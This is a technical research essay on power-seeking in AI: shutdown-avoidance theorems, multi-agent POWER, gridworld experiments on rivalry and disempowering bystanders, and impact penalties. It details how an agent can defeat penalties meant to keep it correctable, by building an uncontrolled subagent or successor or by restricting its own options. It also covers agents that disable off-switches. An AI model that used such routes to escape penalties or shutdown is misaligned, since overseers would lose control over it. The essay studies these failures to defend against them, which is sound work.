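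Training also rules out many goals, which matters because of Thorstad's objection. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

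Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Rearranging the rewards of unseen states doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training data. Suppose the agent can shut down or go to any of n states it can keep returning to. If it is patient enough, at least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training data favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% when n is nine.

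Their model gives the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues' model repeats it at every later step. All rewards are also zero or positive, so an agent that shuts down gives up possible later rewards. These assumptions already favour avoiding shutdown. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, one room to stay in and independent uniform rewards, the agent avoids shutdown for 95% of goals, compared with 50% if the shutdown reward repeated.

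The result only partly answers Thorstad's objection. It shows why good behavior in training can't by itself rule out a goal that favors avoiding shutdown later. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent acquires a goal, and that every goal that fits the training data is equally likely. Someone who has learned to help old ladies at home will probably help them abroad too, even though robbing them there would fit the person's past behavior equally well. Whether AI systems generalize in a similar way is an empirical question, which counting goals can't settle.

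It is also uncertain whether trained systems have suitable goals at all. Turner has doubted that they adopt their reward function as a goal since the 2022 post *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the three settings in which researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric distributions of rewards, learned goals that fit the training data, and reinforcement learning in small gridworlds. It leaves open whether frontier AI systems internally represent shutdown as having negative value.

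## Checking a convergence result when other agents are present

The theorems about goals and power describe a single decision-maker. When only one agent can act, its policies are the only policies, so POWER and joint power are equal in every state. If the agent in Turner and colleagues' building shuts down in the lobby, its options shrink to one, and so do the world's possibilities, because no one else can act. The proof therefore works equally well whether the result is read as a claim about the agent's power or about the world's possibilities.

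Separating the indexical and world-centric readings requires adding a second agent and repeating the calculation from each agent's point of view. Putting a person into the transition probabilities isn't enough, because the person's choices still don't vary. The three checks below are worked illustrations, mostly in the hall with four doors, and not published theorems. Unless stated otherwise, rewards are independent and uniform, and the agents are very patient.

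### Taking a key that someone else would have used

The key is on the table. If the AI leaves it, the person picks it up. The results table shows the result of the AI's choice from three points of view. In the first row, only the AI's choices vary, and the person would always open door two. In the second, only the person's choices vary, and an AI with the key would always open door three. In the third, the AI and the person pursue the same goal.

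| Whose goal and whose choices | Goals that favor the AI taking the key | POWER if the AI takes it | POWER if the AI leaves it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's | 7/8 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| The person's | 1/8 | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Both parties', with a shared goal | 1/2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |

The 1/8 in the second row is the share of goals that rank door three highest and also reward "the AI has the key" slightly more than "the person has the key". In the third row, either holder can open the best door, so the choice depends only on that small difference, and the goals split evenly. "Most goals favor taking the key" is therefore a result about indexical power, because it is true of the AI's goals but false of the person's, and there is a tie for goals they share.

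Other convergence results hold from both viewpoints. Suppose the key slides down a drain if the AI leaves it, and no door ever opens. Taking the key is then best for 4/5 of the AI's possible goals and for 4/5 of the goals the two parties might share. In a similar example, Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. They expect optimal policies to avoid immediately breaking the vase, because that only removes options. Breaking the vase removes those options for everybody.

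We can test a claim that most goals favor some action by letting everyone's choices vary and counting the goals for and against it again. If the count becomes even, the action only moves control from one party to another. If most goals still favor the action, it also creates or protects possibilities.

### Building a successor and shutting down

For their shutdown result, Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a single terminal state. This fits the "game over" screen in Pac-Man, but the world usually continues after an AI is switched off.

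Suppose the AI holds the key and has three kinds of options. It can open a door itself. It can switch itself off with the key locked inside its casing, so that every door stays closed. Or it can build a successor, program it to open a particular door, hand it the key and then switch itself off. There are nine possible endings: four with the AI on and a door open, four with the AI off and a door open, and one with the AI off and every door closed.

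Without the successor, only five of these endings exist, and switching off is best for 1/5 of goals. With the successor, an ending with the AI off is best for 5/9 of goals.

The corollary requires shutdown to be a single terminal state, and that condition fails here. "The AI is off and the successor has the key" is not terminal, because the successor then opens a door, and the AI is off in five different terminal states. The corollary still holds for each of these five separately, so most goals favor ending up somewhere other than, for example, "the AI is off and door three is open". But it doesn't follow that most goals favor avoiding all five. The four endings in which the AI opens a door and the four in which its successor does are copies of each other, so Theorem 6.13 gives a tie between the two sets.

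This resembles Thorstad's Dreamland, which also replaces one shutdown state with many. The reply to Dreamland, that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, doesn't work here because the states differ in which door is open, and the AI may care about that.

Once the AI has handed over the key and switched off, its POWER falls from 0.9 to 0.5, because it can no longer change which door opens. But its actual goal may be no less likely to be achieved. Suppose the goal is "door three is open" and building the successor takes one step. At γ = 0.9, this delay reduces the AI's expected reward from 9 to 8.1. The delay matters less as the AI becomes more patient.

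The AI may even do better by shutting down. Suppose its clumsy arm opens the intended door only 70% of the time, so acting alone is worth 6.3. The successor has a steady arm but needs the AI's computer, so it can't start until the AI stops. Shutting down is then worth 8.1, but would be worth only about 2.0 if the successor picked a door at random. The AI therefore has strong reason to care what the successor wants, but this goal gives it no reason to care about its own survival.

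The same example is an exception to Tarsney's claim that survival removes no lotteries from an agent's set. The argument is that a surviving agent can still do nothing. This is usually reasonable, but the AI with the clumsy arm can't get the successor's certain success while it is still running, so survival removes that lottery from its set as well as adding others.

Tarsney lists self-preservation and the preservation of one's final goals as separate candidates for convergent goals. They usually go together because, as Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. But if a successor can fetch it, only the preservation of final goals still holds as a convergent goal. Most goals in this example favor control by something that shares the goal, whether or not it is the original agent. An AI that accepts shutdown has therefore not necessarily given up control, and anyone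 testing for power-seeking would also have to check what it leaves running.

Joint power after the handover is 4/5 if the successor counts as an agent, because it could open any door. If it counts as a machine with a fixed program and nobody else can interfere, joint power is 1/2.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

In the first check, the AI's POWER rose by exactly as much as the person's fell, but this isn't a general law. Tarsney describes a group ordering pizza. They all happen to want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would go along. Each of them can therefore bring about any order with certainty, so each has absolute power.

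A person's individual power is what they can achieve if the others keep their present dispositions, so adding up several people's power doesn't show what they can all achieve at the same time. For example, each member of a group might have the power to choose the pizza they share, but if one asked for a plain pizza just as another asked for anchovies, at least one of them would be disappointed.

Something similar happens in the hall. Suppose the person would pick up the key and then open whichever door the AI names. The AI's POWER is then 4/5 without the key. The person's is also 4/5, since they could stop deferring at any time. The share of the AI's goals that favor taking the key drops from 7/8 to 1/2. If the AI took the key anyway and always opened the same door, the person's POWER would fall by 0.3 and the AI's would not rise.

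An AI that can't count on such deference might try to produce it, for example by persuading the person to follow its advice. If it succeeds, its POWER rises from 1/2 to 4/5, but the person's stays at 4/5, because the formula uses the best policy the person could follow, however unlikely they are to follow it. The version of POWER for imperfect agents is more sensible here, since the person's value falls to 1/2 if the AI's advice has nothing to do with what they want. Detecting manipulation therefore requires using people's actual policies.

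Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent can then be sure of an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent goal.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. This goes beyond their theorems, which do not cover the other agents' POWER. The nearest evidence they cite comes from simulations in which agents that minimized a human player's empowerment behaved as adversaries and agents that maximized it were helpful. Those agents' goals were about the human's power, whereas the conjecture concerns harm as a side effect of almost any goal.

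Thorstad considers the argument that an agent that wants to keep its options open could benefit from more resources, and might also take resources from people to stop them from closing those options. He replies, following Gallow, that disempowering people can also close options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. For example, if a door opens only when an AI and a person push it together, an AI that disables the person can no longer open it.

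### A theorem for several players

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, define POWER for several agents at once. Each player receives a goal at random, and the players' goals may be related. They then choose their actions at the same time. A strategy specifies how a player acts for each goal they might receive. Player i's POWER is

$$\text{POWER}(i,\sigma)=\mathbb E_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i} f_i(t_i,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\right]$$

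Here tᵢ is player i's goal, aᵢ is player i's action, and σ₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. The function f gives player i's expected reward over the goals the others might have and the actions they might take. The measure is still indexical because the maximum is taken only over player i's actions.

Stavrianos and Turner motivate their multi-agent definition of power with a team project. You can expect the best possible result if your teammates do exactly what you want, and the worst if they sabotage everything you try. Most teams fall somewhere in between because each member's goals partly overlap with yours. Your power therefore depends on your team, even if your own abilities stay the same.

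Their theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, so that whatever one player gains the others lose. For every set of strategies,

$$\sum_i \text{POWER}(i,\sigma)\ \ge\ c$$

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

A player's best action is worth at least as much as the action their strategy selects, so each player's POWER is at least as large as their expected reward. These expected rewards add up to c, so the players' total POWER is at least c. It equals c only if every player already chooses a best action for every goal they might have.

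Suppose a win in chess is worth 1 and a loss −1, and a draw counts as a win for black, so the two players' rewards always add up to 0. If two beginners play so badly that a perfect opponent would be certain to beat either of them, each has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2. As they improve, each makes fewer mistakes for the other to exploit, and the total falls towards 0.

In a more worrying example from the hall, the AI has the key and the person's reward for each door is 1 minus the AI's, so c is 1. If the AI ignores its goal and always opens door two, its POWER is 0.8 and the person's is 0.5. If it starts opening whichever door gives it the most reward, its own POWER stays at 0.8, but the person's falls to 0.2, and the total is exactly 1. Stavrianos and Turner use the term power-scarcity to mean that one player's gain in POWER generally comes at another's expense. They suggest that power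 becomes scarcer as agents become smarter and take the opportunities available to them. In a follow-up, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, Stavrianos starts from this idea and expects unaligned agents to compete for power as they become more capable.

The person's POWER falls from 0.5 to 0.2 because the AI's choices now depend on a goal opposed to the person's. The person hasn't lost any control, though, since they could only wait in either case. Their POWER would be 0.5 if the AI's goal were unrelated to theirs and 0.8 if the two goals were identical. Single-agent POWER is 0.5 in all these cases, as long as the door the AI opens stays fixed while the person's goal varies. Multi-agent POWER therefore combines what people can do with how well others happen to serve them. A person whose AI shares their goals scores highly on it, even if the AI would ignore them if they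 changed their mind.

Stavrianos and Turner proved their result only for games in which interests are completely opposed and everyone moves once. At the other extreme, they suspected that if all players have identical rewards, the total POWER equals what it would be if each player's teammates did exactly what that player wanted. This can't be true of every equilibrium. In the example of the door that needs two people to push it, suppose each person gets a reward of 1 if it opens. If each expects the other to stand still, neither gains by pushing, so standing still is an equilibrium and both have a POWER of 0. If either could count on the other's help, that person's POWER would be 1. A measure of joint power does capture what the pair could do, because it varies both their choices together.

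### Measuring rivalry in gridworlds

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022, *Instrumental convergence*) tested how POWER behaves when a simulated human and an AI move around the same maze, which has 31 open cells. The human first learns a best policy for each of many goals while the AI moves at random. The program then freezes these policies, and the AI learns its best response to each. This order is meant to represent an AI that learns much faster than people. Each agent's POWER in a given pair of positions is the reward it can expect there, averaged over many pairs of goals.

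The maze experiments gave the two agents unrelated goals. Harris and Suo then compared the agents' POWER across all pairs of positions. A negative correlation means that positions where one agent has more POWER tend to be those where the other has less.

| Planning horizon | Correlation if the agents can share a cell | Correlation if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
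| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The human had more POWER when the AI was in a corridor than when it was at a junction, where the AI had more choices. In one comparison, the human's POWER was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor next to it and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. The AI's own POWER hardly depended on where the human was.

Forbidding the agents from sharing a cell had opposite effects at short and long horizons. Short-sighted agents got in each other's way when they were adjacent, which lowered the POWER of both. They therefore had a common interest in keeping apart, and the correlation became less negative. In the comparison above, the human's POWER with the AI next to it fell to 0.640, now below the 0.651 it had with the AI at the junction. With long horizons, the AI could use the rule against the human. The AI's POWER was highest, and the human's much lower, when the human was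 in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the exit. As Harris and Suo increased γ, signs of this tactic appeared quite suddenly somewhere above 0.9.

In an earlier experiment in the series, on a 3-by-3 map, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5 when their goals were independent. When the agents had identical goals, they had identical POWER everywhere. For mixtures of these two cases, the correlation in POWER reached zero only when the correlation between the goals was about 0.2. The 0.2 figure depends on the method of mixing, but in this setting unrelated goals weren't enough to avoid conflict. Harris takes the results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, because agents whose final goals didn't compete still tended to compete over intermediate states.

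This conclusion needs a large qualification because of how the experiments define goals. Harris notes that each pair of positions has its own random reward for each agent. When the AI moves, the human therefore faces a new set of rewards, even if nothing blocks the human's way. In effect, the human cares about the AI's position, which the AI chooses. If each agent cared only about its own position and the two could pass through each other, neither would affect the other's POWER, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The values of −0.54 and −0.32 in the table thus come from how the experiments define goals.

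The change from −0.32 to −0.45 is better evidence of rivalry over something useful, since it appears when one agent becomes able to block the other. But the simulated human never learns to avoid the trap, because its policies were formed when the AI moved at random. A person who knew about the danger might stay out of the corridor. Harris also reports that the AI's initial behavior affected the results fairly strongly in early tests, and says the conclusions rest on anecdotal examples rather than a systematic study.

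A more recent study, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), varies the environment much more widely and adds a bystander. A user, the bystander and an AI assistant share a gridworld with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learns to increase the user's effective empowerment and has no goal concerning the bystander. Yang and colleagues say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment, added up over an episode with later steps discounted, is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

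They compare this to an assistant that manages one person's calendar and keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The assistant doesn't need to know that colleagues want the rooms.

Suppose that, in the hall, the AI has the key while the user and the bystander each call out a door chosen at random. If the AI tosses a coin to decide whom to obey, each person has 0.45 bits of effective empowerment. If it always obeys the user, the user has 2 bits and the bystander has 0, so the user gains far more than the bystander loses. Measured by POWER, however, the user goes from 0.65 to 0.8 and the bystander from 0.65 to 0.5, so the gain and the loss are equal. Whether transferring power from one person to another looks like a net gain can therefore depend on the measure.

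Yang and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for disempowerment. It concerns actions that raise the user's long-term empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. If the assistant chooses such actions often enough, and the bystander's total losses from them exceed any gains elsewhere, the bystander ends up disempowered. This follows almost directly from adding up the losses and gains, and it does not show how often such actions are worthwhile for an assistant.

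In the experiments, between 27% and 96% of randomly generated environments led to disempowerment, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective. The rate varied greatly between objectives even when the maps stayed the same, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. As in Harris and Suo's experiments, the people followed fixed policies, so the bystanders couldn't learn to get around the assistant.

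## Penalising gains in power, and how a second agent defeats the penalty

An AI can disempower people without having any goal that concerns them, as the assistants in Yang and colleagues' gridworlds did. Designers can't list every such side effect in advance, but they can lower an agent's reward when its abilities change. Many impact penalties of this kind fit a pattern that Krakovna and colleagues described:

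$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda\sum_k w_k\, f\big(V_k(s)-V_k(s')\big)$$

Here s is the state the agent has reached, and s′ is the baseline. V_k measures how well the agent could do by standard k, such as one auxiliary goal. The weights w_k set how much each standard matters, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty. The function f determines which differences count:

- The rectifier, f(x) = max(x, 0), counts only gains in ability.
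- The inverse rectifier, f(x) = max(−x, 0), counts only losses.
- The absolute value, f(x) = |x|, counts both, and equals the sum of the other two.

To get relative reachability from this formula, let k range over all states, let V_k(s) be the reachability of state k from s, give every state the same weight, and count only losses. To get attainable utility preservation, let k range over a set of auxiliary goals, let V_k be the agent's attainable utility for goal k, and use the absolute value. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, wrote the second penalty in terms of actions:

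$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then switched to pursuing that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The denominator turns the penalty into a fraction of the agent's total ability, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

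In the hall with four doors, suppose there is one auxiliary goal per door, each weighted 1/4, and the person would open door two. At γ = 0.9, taking the key raises the AI's attainable utility from 0 to 9 for the other three doors and leaves it at 9 for door two, an average gain of 6.75. Before scaling by λ, a penalty on gains or on all changes is 6.75, while a penalty on losses alone is 0.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains in an agent's ability to pursue goals, even though one of those goals might be the right one, because people must remain able to correct the agent. Suppose someone will switch the agent off unless it hides. Hiding leaves the agent far more able to pursue goals than it would be if it did nothing, so a penalty on losses of ability alone wouldn't discourage hiding.

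### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works well if only the agent changes the world, but otherwise it can give the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small model of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a certain square. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state where the dish is intact. Agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties therefore took the dish off the belt.

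The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline may give the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back.

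Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. The baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had acted as it did up to the latest step and then done nothing. The agent receives one penalty for each action and is never penalised for doing nothing.

In its simplest form, however, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Both groups therefore added inaction rollouts, which forecast what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the forecast from the actual state but not in the forecast from the baseline.

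Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent harm that its own earlier action would cause. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020; Vika is Krakovna's online name) gives the example of a car that must accelerate to reach its destination, while further along the road a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent receives the penalty for the predicted accident when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. Once it has accelerated, the car will hit the pedestrian by default, so the agent gains nothing by braking, and braking may even add a further penalty.

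Vika suggests returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains done. The agent then loses reward if it puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that continuing rewards give the agent a new reason to resist shutdown. They also point out that some tasks have no final state, and that doing nothing is not always safe. If an agent driving on a highway does nothing, it will probably crash.

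In Vika's account, a baseline describes what happens by default, so that the agent isn't penalised for changes it didn't cause. It is therefore not a standard of good behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise distinguishes baselines for measuring impact from reference values for judging how well an agent performs.

### Early tests of attainable utility preservation

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested their penalty in five tiny gridworlds, each with one tempting side effect. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. It usually got a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The researchers also deducted 2 points for the side effect when scoring the agent's performance, but the agent never observed it. The auxiliary goals were 30 random reward functions, which contained no information about the side effects.

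The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each gridworld. "Crate" means not pushing a crate into a corner, and "person" means not bumping into someone. "Off-switch" means not disabling the switch, even though the agent then couldn't reach its goal. "Vase" means not putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and "pallet" means not blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
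| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attainable utility preservation, stepwise baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, with the inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, with the starting state as baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The same, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, without a model for forecasting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
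| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The off-switch results support penalising gains. The agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while an otherwise identical agent penalised for gains as well left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline for both relative reachability and attainable utility.

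The agent without a model failed this test because it compared only one step ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to gain only 1. Comparing against a rollout in which the agent keeps doing nothing gives the full difference, because that rollout ends in shutdown.

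Turner and colleagues also found that as few as five random auxiliary goals prevented the side effect with the crate. The strength of the penalty, λ, mattered too. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary ability to zero, so finishing incurred a penalty of λ and gave a net reward of 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the agent that learned without a model never finished.

Turner and colleagues suggested that designers start with a strong penalty and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warned that this may be unsafe, because a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to causing serious harm.

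In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die according to fixed rules. The agent got rewards for creating gray cells in marked areas or removing red cells. The reward ignored green cells, and the side-effect score measured how far their final arrangement differed from what it would have been without the agent. This was the follow-up study with a single auxiliary goal that Turner described in the AXRP interview.

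| Task | Side effects compared with the same learner without a penalty | Task reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells, with more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

For comparison, the researchers trained an agent that was penalised for any difference from the starting state. This agent caused fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks where little changed by itself. When new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually got no reward. As in the sushi example, the starting state was a poor baseline in a changing world.

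Neither set of experiments gave the agent a way to build a second agent, so they could not test the weakness that Armstrong identified.

### Why the penalty misses the pair's power

Suppose agent A has built a subagent, B. Let v_k be the expected reward for goal k, given what both of them do. B may react to A, so write σ(π_A) for the policy that B follows if A follows π_A. A's own attainable utility and the joint attainable utility of the pair are then

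$$V_k^{A}(s)=\max_{\pi_A} v_k\big(s;\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)\big),\qquad V_k^{AB}(s)=\max_{\pi_A,\pi_B} v_k\big(s;\pi_A,\pi_B\big)$$

The second maximum includes every combination in the first, because B could always follow σ(π_A). The pair's joint power is therefore at least as large as A's own:

$$V_k^{AB}(s)\ \ge\ V_k^{A}(s)$$

Let c_k be the baseline value, which A can't change if the baseline is inaction since the start. For a penalty on losses, the inequality gives

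$$\max\big(c_k-V_k^{AB},\,0\big)\ \le\ \max\big(c_k-V_k^{A},\,0\big)$$

The pair can't have lost more ability than A has lost. If the penalty keeps A's losses small, the pair's losses are also small, even though B doesn't appear in the formula.

For a penalty on gains, the inequality is reversed:

$$\max\big(V_k^{AB}-c_k,\,0\big)\ \ge\ \max\big(V_k^{A}-c_k,\,0\big)$$

A's penalty can now be zero while the pair has gained a great deal of power. But the penalty still has some effect, because A's attainable utility is a maximum, and whatever the two agents actually do can't exceed it:

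$$v_k\big(s;\pi_A,\sigma(\pi_A)\big)\ \le\ V_k^{A}(s)$$

If A keeps its attainable utility for goal k at or below the baseline, the pair's actual behavior can't be expected to achieve more than the baseline value for that goal. The penalty was meant to stop A from becoming able to exceed the baseline, but when A has a subagent, it only stops the pair from actually exceeding it.

Suppose a robot in the hall has the key, ignores the AI, and will open door two, as the person would have done. The AI's attainable utilities are the same as in the baseline, so its penalty is 0. The AI and the robot could together open any door, and a penalty on their joint gains would be 6.75. If the robot will open door three instead, the AI's attainable utility for that door rises from 0 to 9. A penalty on gains is then 2.25, even though the AI has no control over the robot. The penalty depends on which door the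 robot will open, not on which other doors it could have opened.

### Eight steps from the red button

This algebra applies to distances in the gridworld with the red button, from *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto that button. A's task is to get a robot onto a blue button, which gives a reward of 1 the first time it happens. The baseline is inaction since the start, and the penalty counts only gains.

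A starts eight steps from the red button, so at γ = 0.9 the baseline value is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. Without a subagent, A incurs no penalty as long as it stays at least eight steps from the button. A short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one, so a strong penalty makes A take a long route that takes 28 turns. The discounted reward for this route is 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

A subagent can take the short corridor and reach the blue button in nine turns. Ignoring the time needed to build the subagent, the reward is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Building the subagent is better than walking the long route if construction takes fewer than 19 turns and is not itself penalised. If construction takes ten turns, for example, the reward is still worth about 0.14.

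Halfway along the corridor, the subagent stands one step from the red button. The result then depends on whose policies vary:

| Whose policies vary | Attainable utility for the red button | Gain over the baseline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's | 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 | 0 |
| The subagent's | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Both agents' | 0.9 | 0.47 |

The penalty uses the first row. A cannot make the subagent step onto the red button, so A would still have to walk the eight steps itself. If A stood where the subagent is standing, A would incur a penalty for a gain of 0.47.

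This works only if A can't control the subagent. If the subagent obeyed an order to step onto the red button, A could have the button pressed in one step, and its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. A must give up some control to avoid the penalty, which would still apply to an AI that wants to keep direct command of everything it builds.

The penalty also limits what the subagent can do. Suppose the red button lies in the corridor itself, so that any robot passing through must press it. As the subagent approaches, A can get the red button pressed just by waiting, so A's attainable utility rises towards 1 and the gain towards 0.57. A would then do better with a subagent that took the long way round, because the weaker ban allows the subagent to stand next to the red button but not to press it.

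The inverse rectifier gives a different result. In another version of the gridworld, A starts 15 steps from the red button, so the baseline value is 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.21. The subagent has no legs, and A can make it mobile only by giving up its own legs. If the subagent is independent and stays away from the red button, A can no longer get the button pressed. Its attainable utility falls to 0, and it is penalised for a loss of 0.21. If the subagent presses the button, the reward for pressing it is used up, and A is penalised for the same loss from then on. A can avoid the penalty if the subagent obeys orders, but then the pair has kept the ability the penalty was meant to protect.

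The absolute value combines both restrictions. If A started eight steps away and has given up its legs, it must still be able to have the red button pressed, but no sooner than in eight steps. Armstrong acknowledges that this balance may be hard to keep for many auxiliary goals at once, but thinks a capable subagent could satisfy many constraints. The subagent also needn't reduce the penalty to zero. Almost any useful action has some penalty, so A has a reason to build the subagent if that lowers the total.

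### Verdicts on three penalties

Armstrong's conclusions depend on the baseline as well as on f. With the stepwise baseline, A is not penalised for doing nothing. Once the subagent exists, A can do nothing forever, so it is penalised only for the steps that led to the subagent's construction, whatever the subagent does afterwards. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* therefore concludes that a subagent defeats every kind of penalty under this baseline, including twenty billion questions.

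| Penalty | Differences that count | Does a subagent defeat it under stepwise inaction? | Under inaction since the start? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twenty billion questions | Changes in the world | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Losses of the agent's ability | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility preservation | Gains and losses of the agent's ability | Yes | Mostly |

With a stepwise penalty, the forecasts match what will happen if the baseline and the rollouts both assume that A does nothing, and A really does nothing after building the subagent. Armstrong says this case is effectively the same as inaction since the start. Turner and Krakovna tested stepwise penalties with such rollouts, so the last column is a better guide to those penalties than the stepwise column, at least for effects within the period the rollouts cover.

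The subagent doesn't defeat the "twenty billion questions" penalty (last column) because the baseline world contains neither A's actions nor the subagent's, so the penalty covers changes made by either of them. This is the main advantage of a world-centric penalty, although such a penalty still misses power that A and the subagent have but don't use.

In this respect, a subagent turns attainable utility preservation into something like Armstrong's twenty billion questions. The result may well be weaker than Armstrong's method, because he hoped his variables would register any expansion by an AI, and nobody chose the auxiliary goals for that purpose. A subagent could become very powerful without noticeably achieving any of those goals.

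A second agent does not defeat relative reachability, but this is because the penalty counts only losses, so it never restrained an agent from gaining power. It was meant to keep the agent from making states unreachable, and that constraint still applies to the pair. If the penalty also counted gains, it would have the same weakness as attainable utility preservation, because the inequality depends on f and not on whether V_k measures reachability or reward.

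In attainable utility preservation, a second agent defeats the penalty on gains in power but not the penalty on losses. The penalty on gains had stopped the agent from disabling its off-switch, and designers need it to prevent a takeover.

### Lowering the penalty by giving up options

An agent may not need a subagent to defeat the penalty. According to *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the problem arises because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. The agent can therefore lower the penalty by restricting its own future choices. In the gridworld, suppose A can disable its ability to turn while walking. It can then go down the short corridor and pass the red button without being able to step onto it. Its attainable utility never rises above 0.43, so a penalty on gains stays at zero and A no longer needs the 28-turn route.

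This makes the agent time-inconsistent, meaning its present and future preferences conflict, so it has a reason to restrict its future self. Smokers do the same when they throw away a pack of cigarettes to avoid smoking one later. But smokers expect to be tempted, whereas A would never step onto the red button, because its task concerns only the blue one. A restricts itself only to change the calculation of what it could have done, and it would even give up some reward to do so.

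The stepwise baseline has the same problem. Suppose a robot starts seven steps from the red button, and its direct route to the blue button comes within three steps of the red one before moving away to seven again. With the absolute value and γ = 0.9, the penalties along the way add up to

$$2\,(0.9^3-0.9^7)\approx 0.50$$

if one ignores discounting of the penalties themselves. Now suppose the robot can first commit itself not to go south for 40 turns, and the red button can be reached only from the north. The earliest it could press the button is then 43 turns away. It pays 0.9⁷ − 0.9⁴³, or about 0.47, for the loss of ability, and nothing more on the way to the blue button. The saving is small here, but the robot has again gained by giving up an option it didn't want.

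*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) considers two possible causes of the inconsistency. The penalty involves a maximum over the agent's own policies, and the stepwise baseline changes at every step. Armstrong shows that the maximum is responsible. A penalty that depends only on the present state and a fixed baseline is an ordinary reward function of the state. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty is a reward function of the previous and present states, provided that the agent's set of available actions doesn't enter the calculation. An agent that maximizes such a reward has no reason to restrict its future actions.

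Twenty billion questions meets this condition because it involves no maximum over policies. A penalty on joint power is world-centric but does not meet the condition, because it maximises over the agent's policies as well as everyone else's. An agent might therefore lower this penalty by giving up an option that nobody else has.

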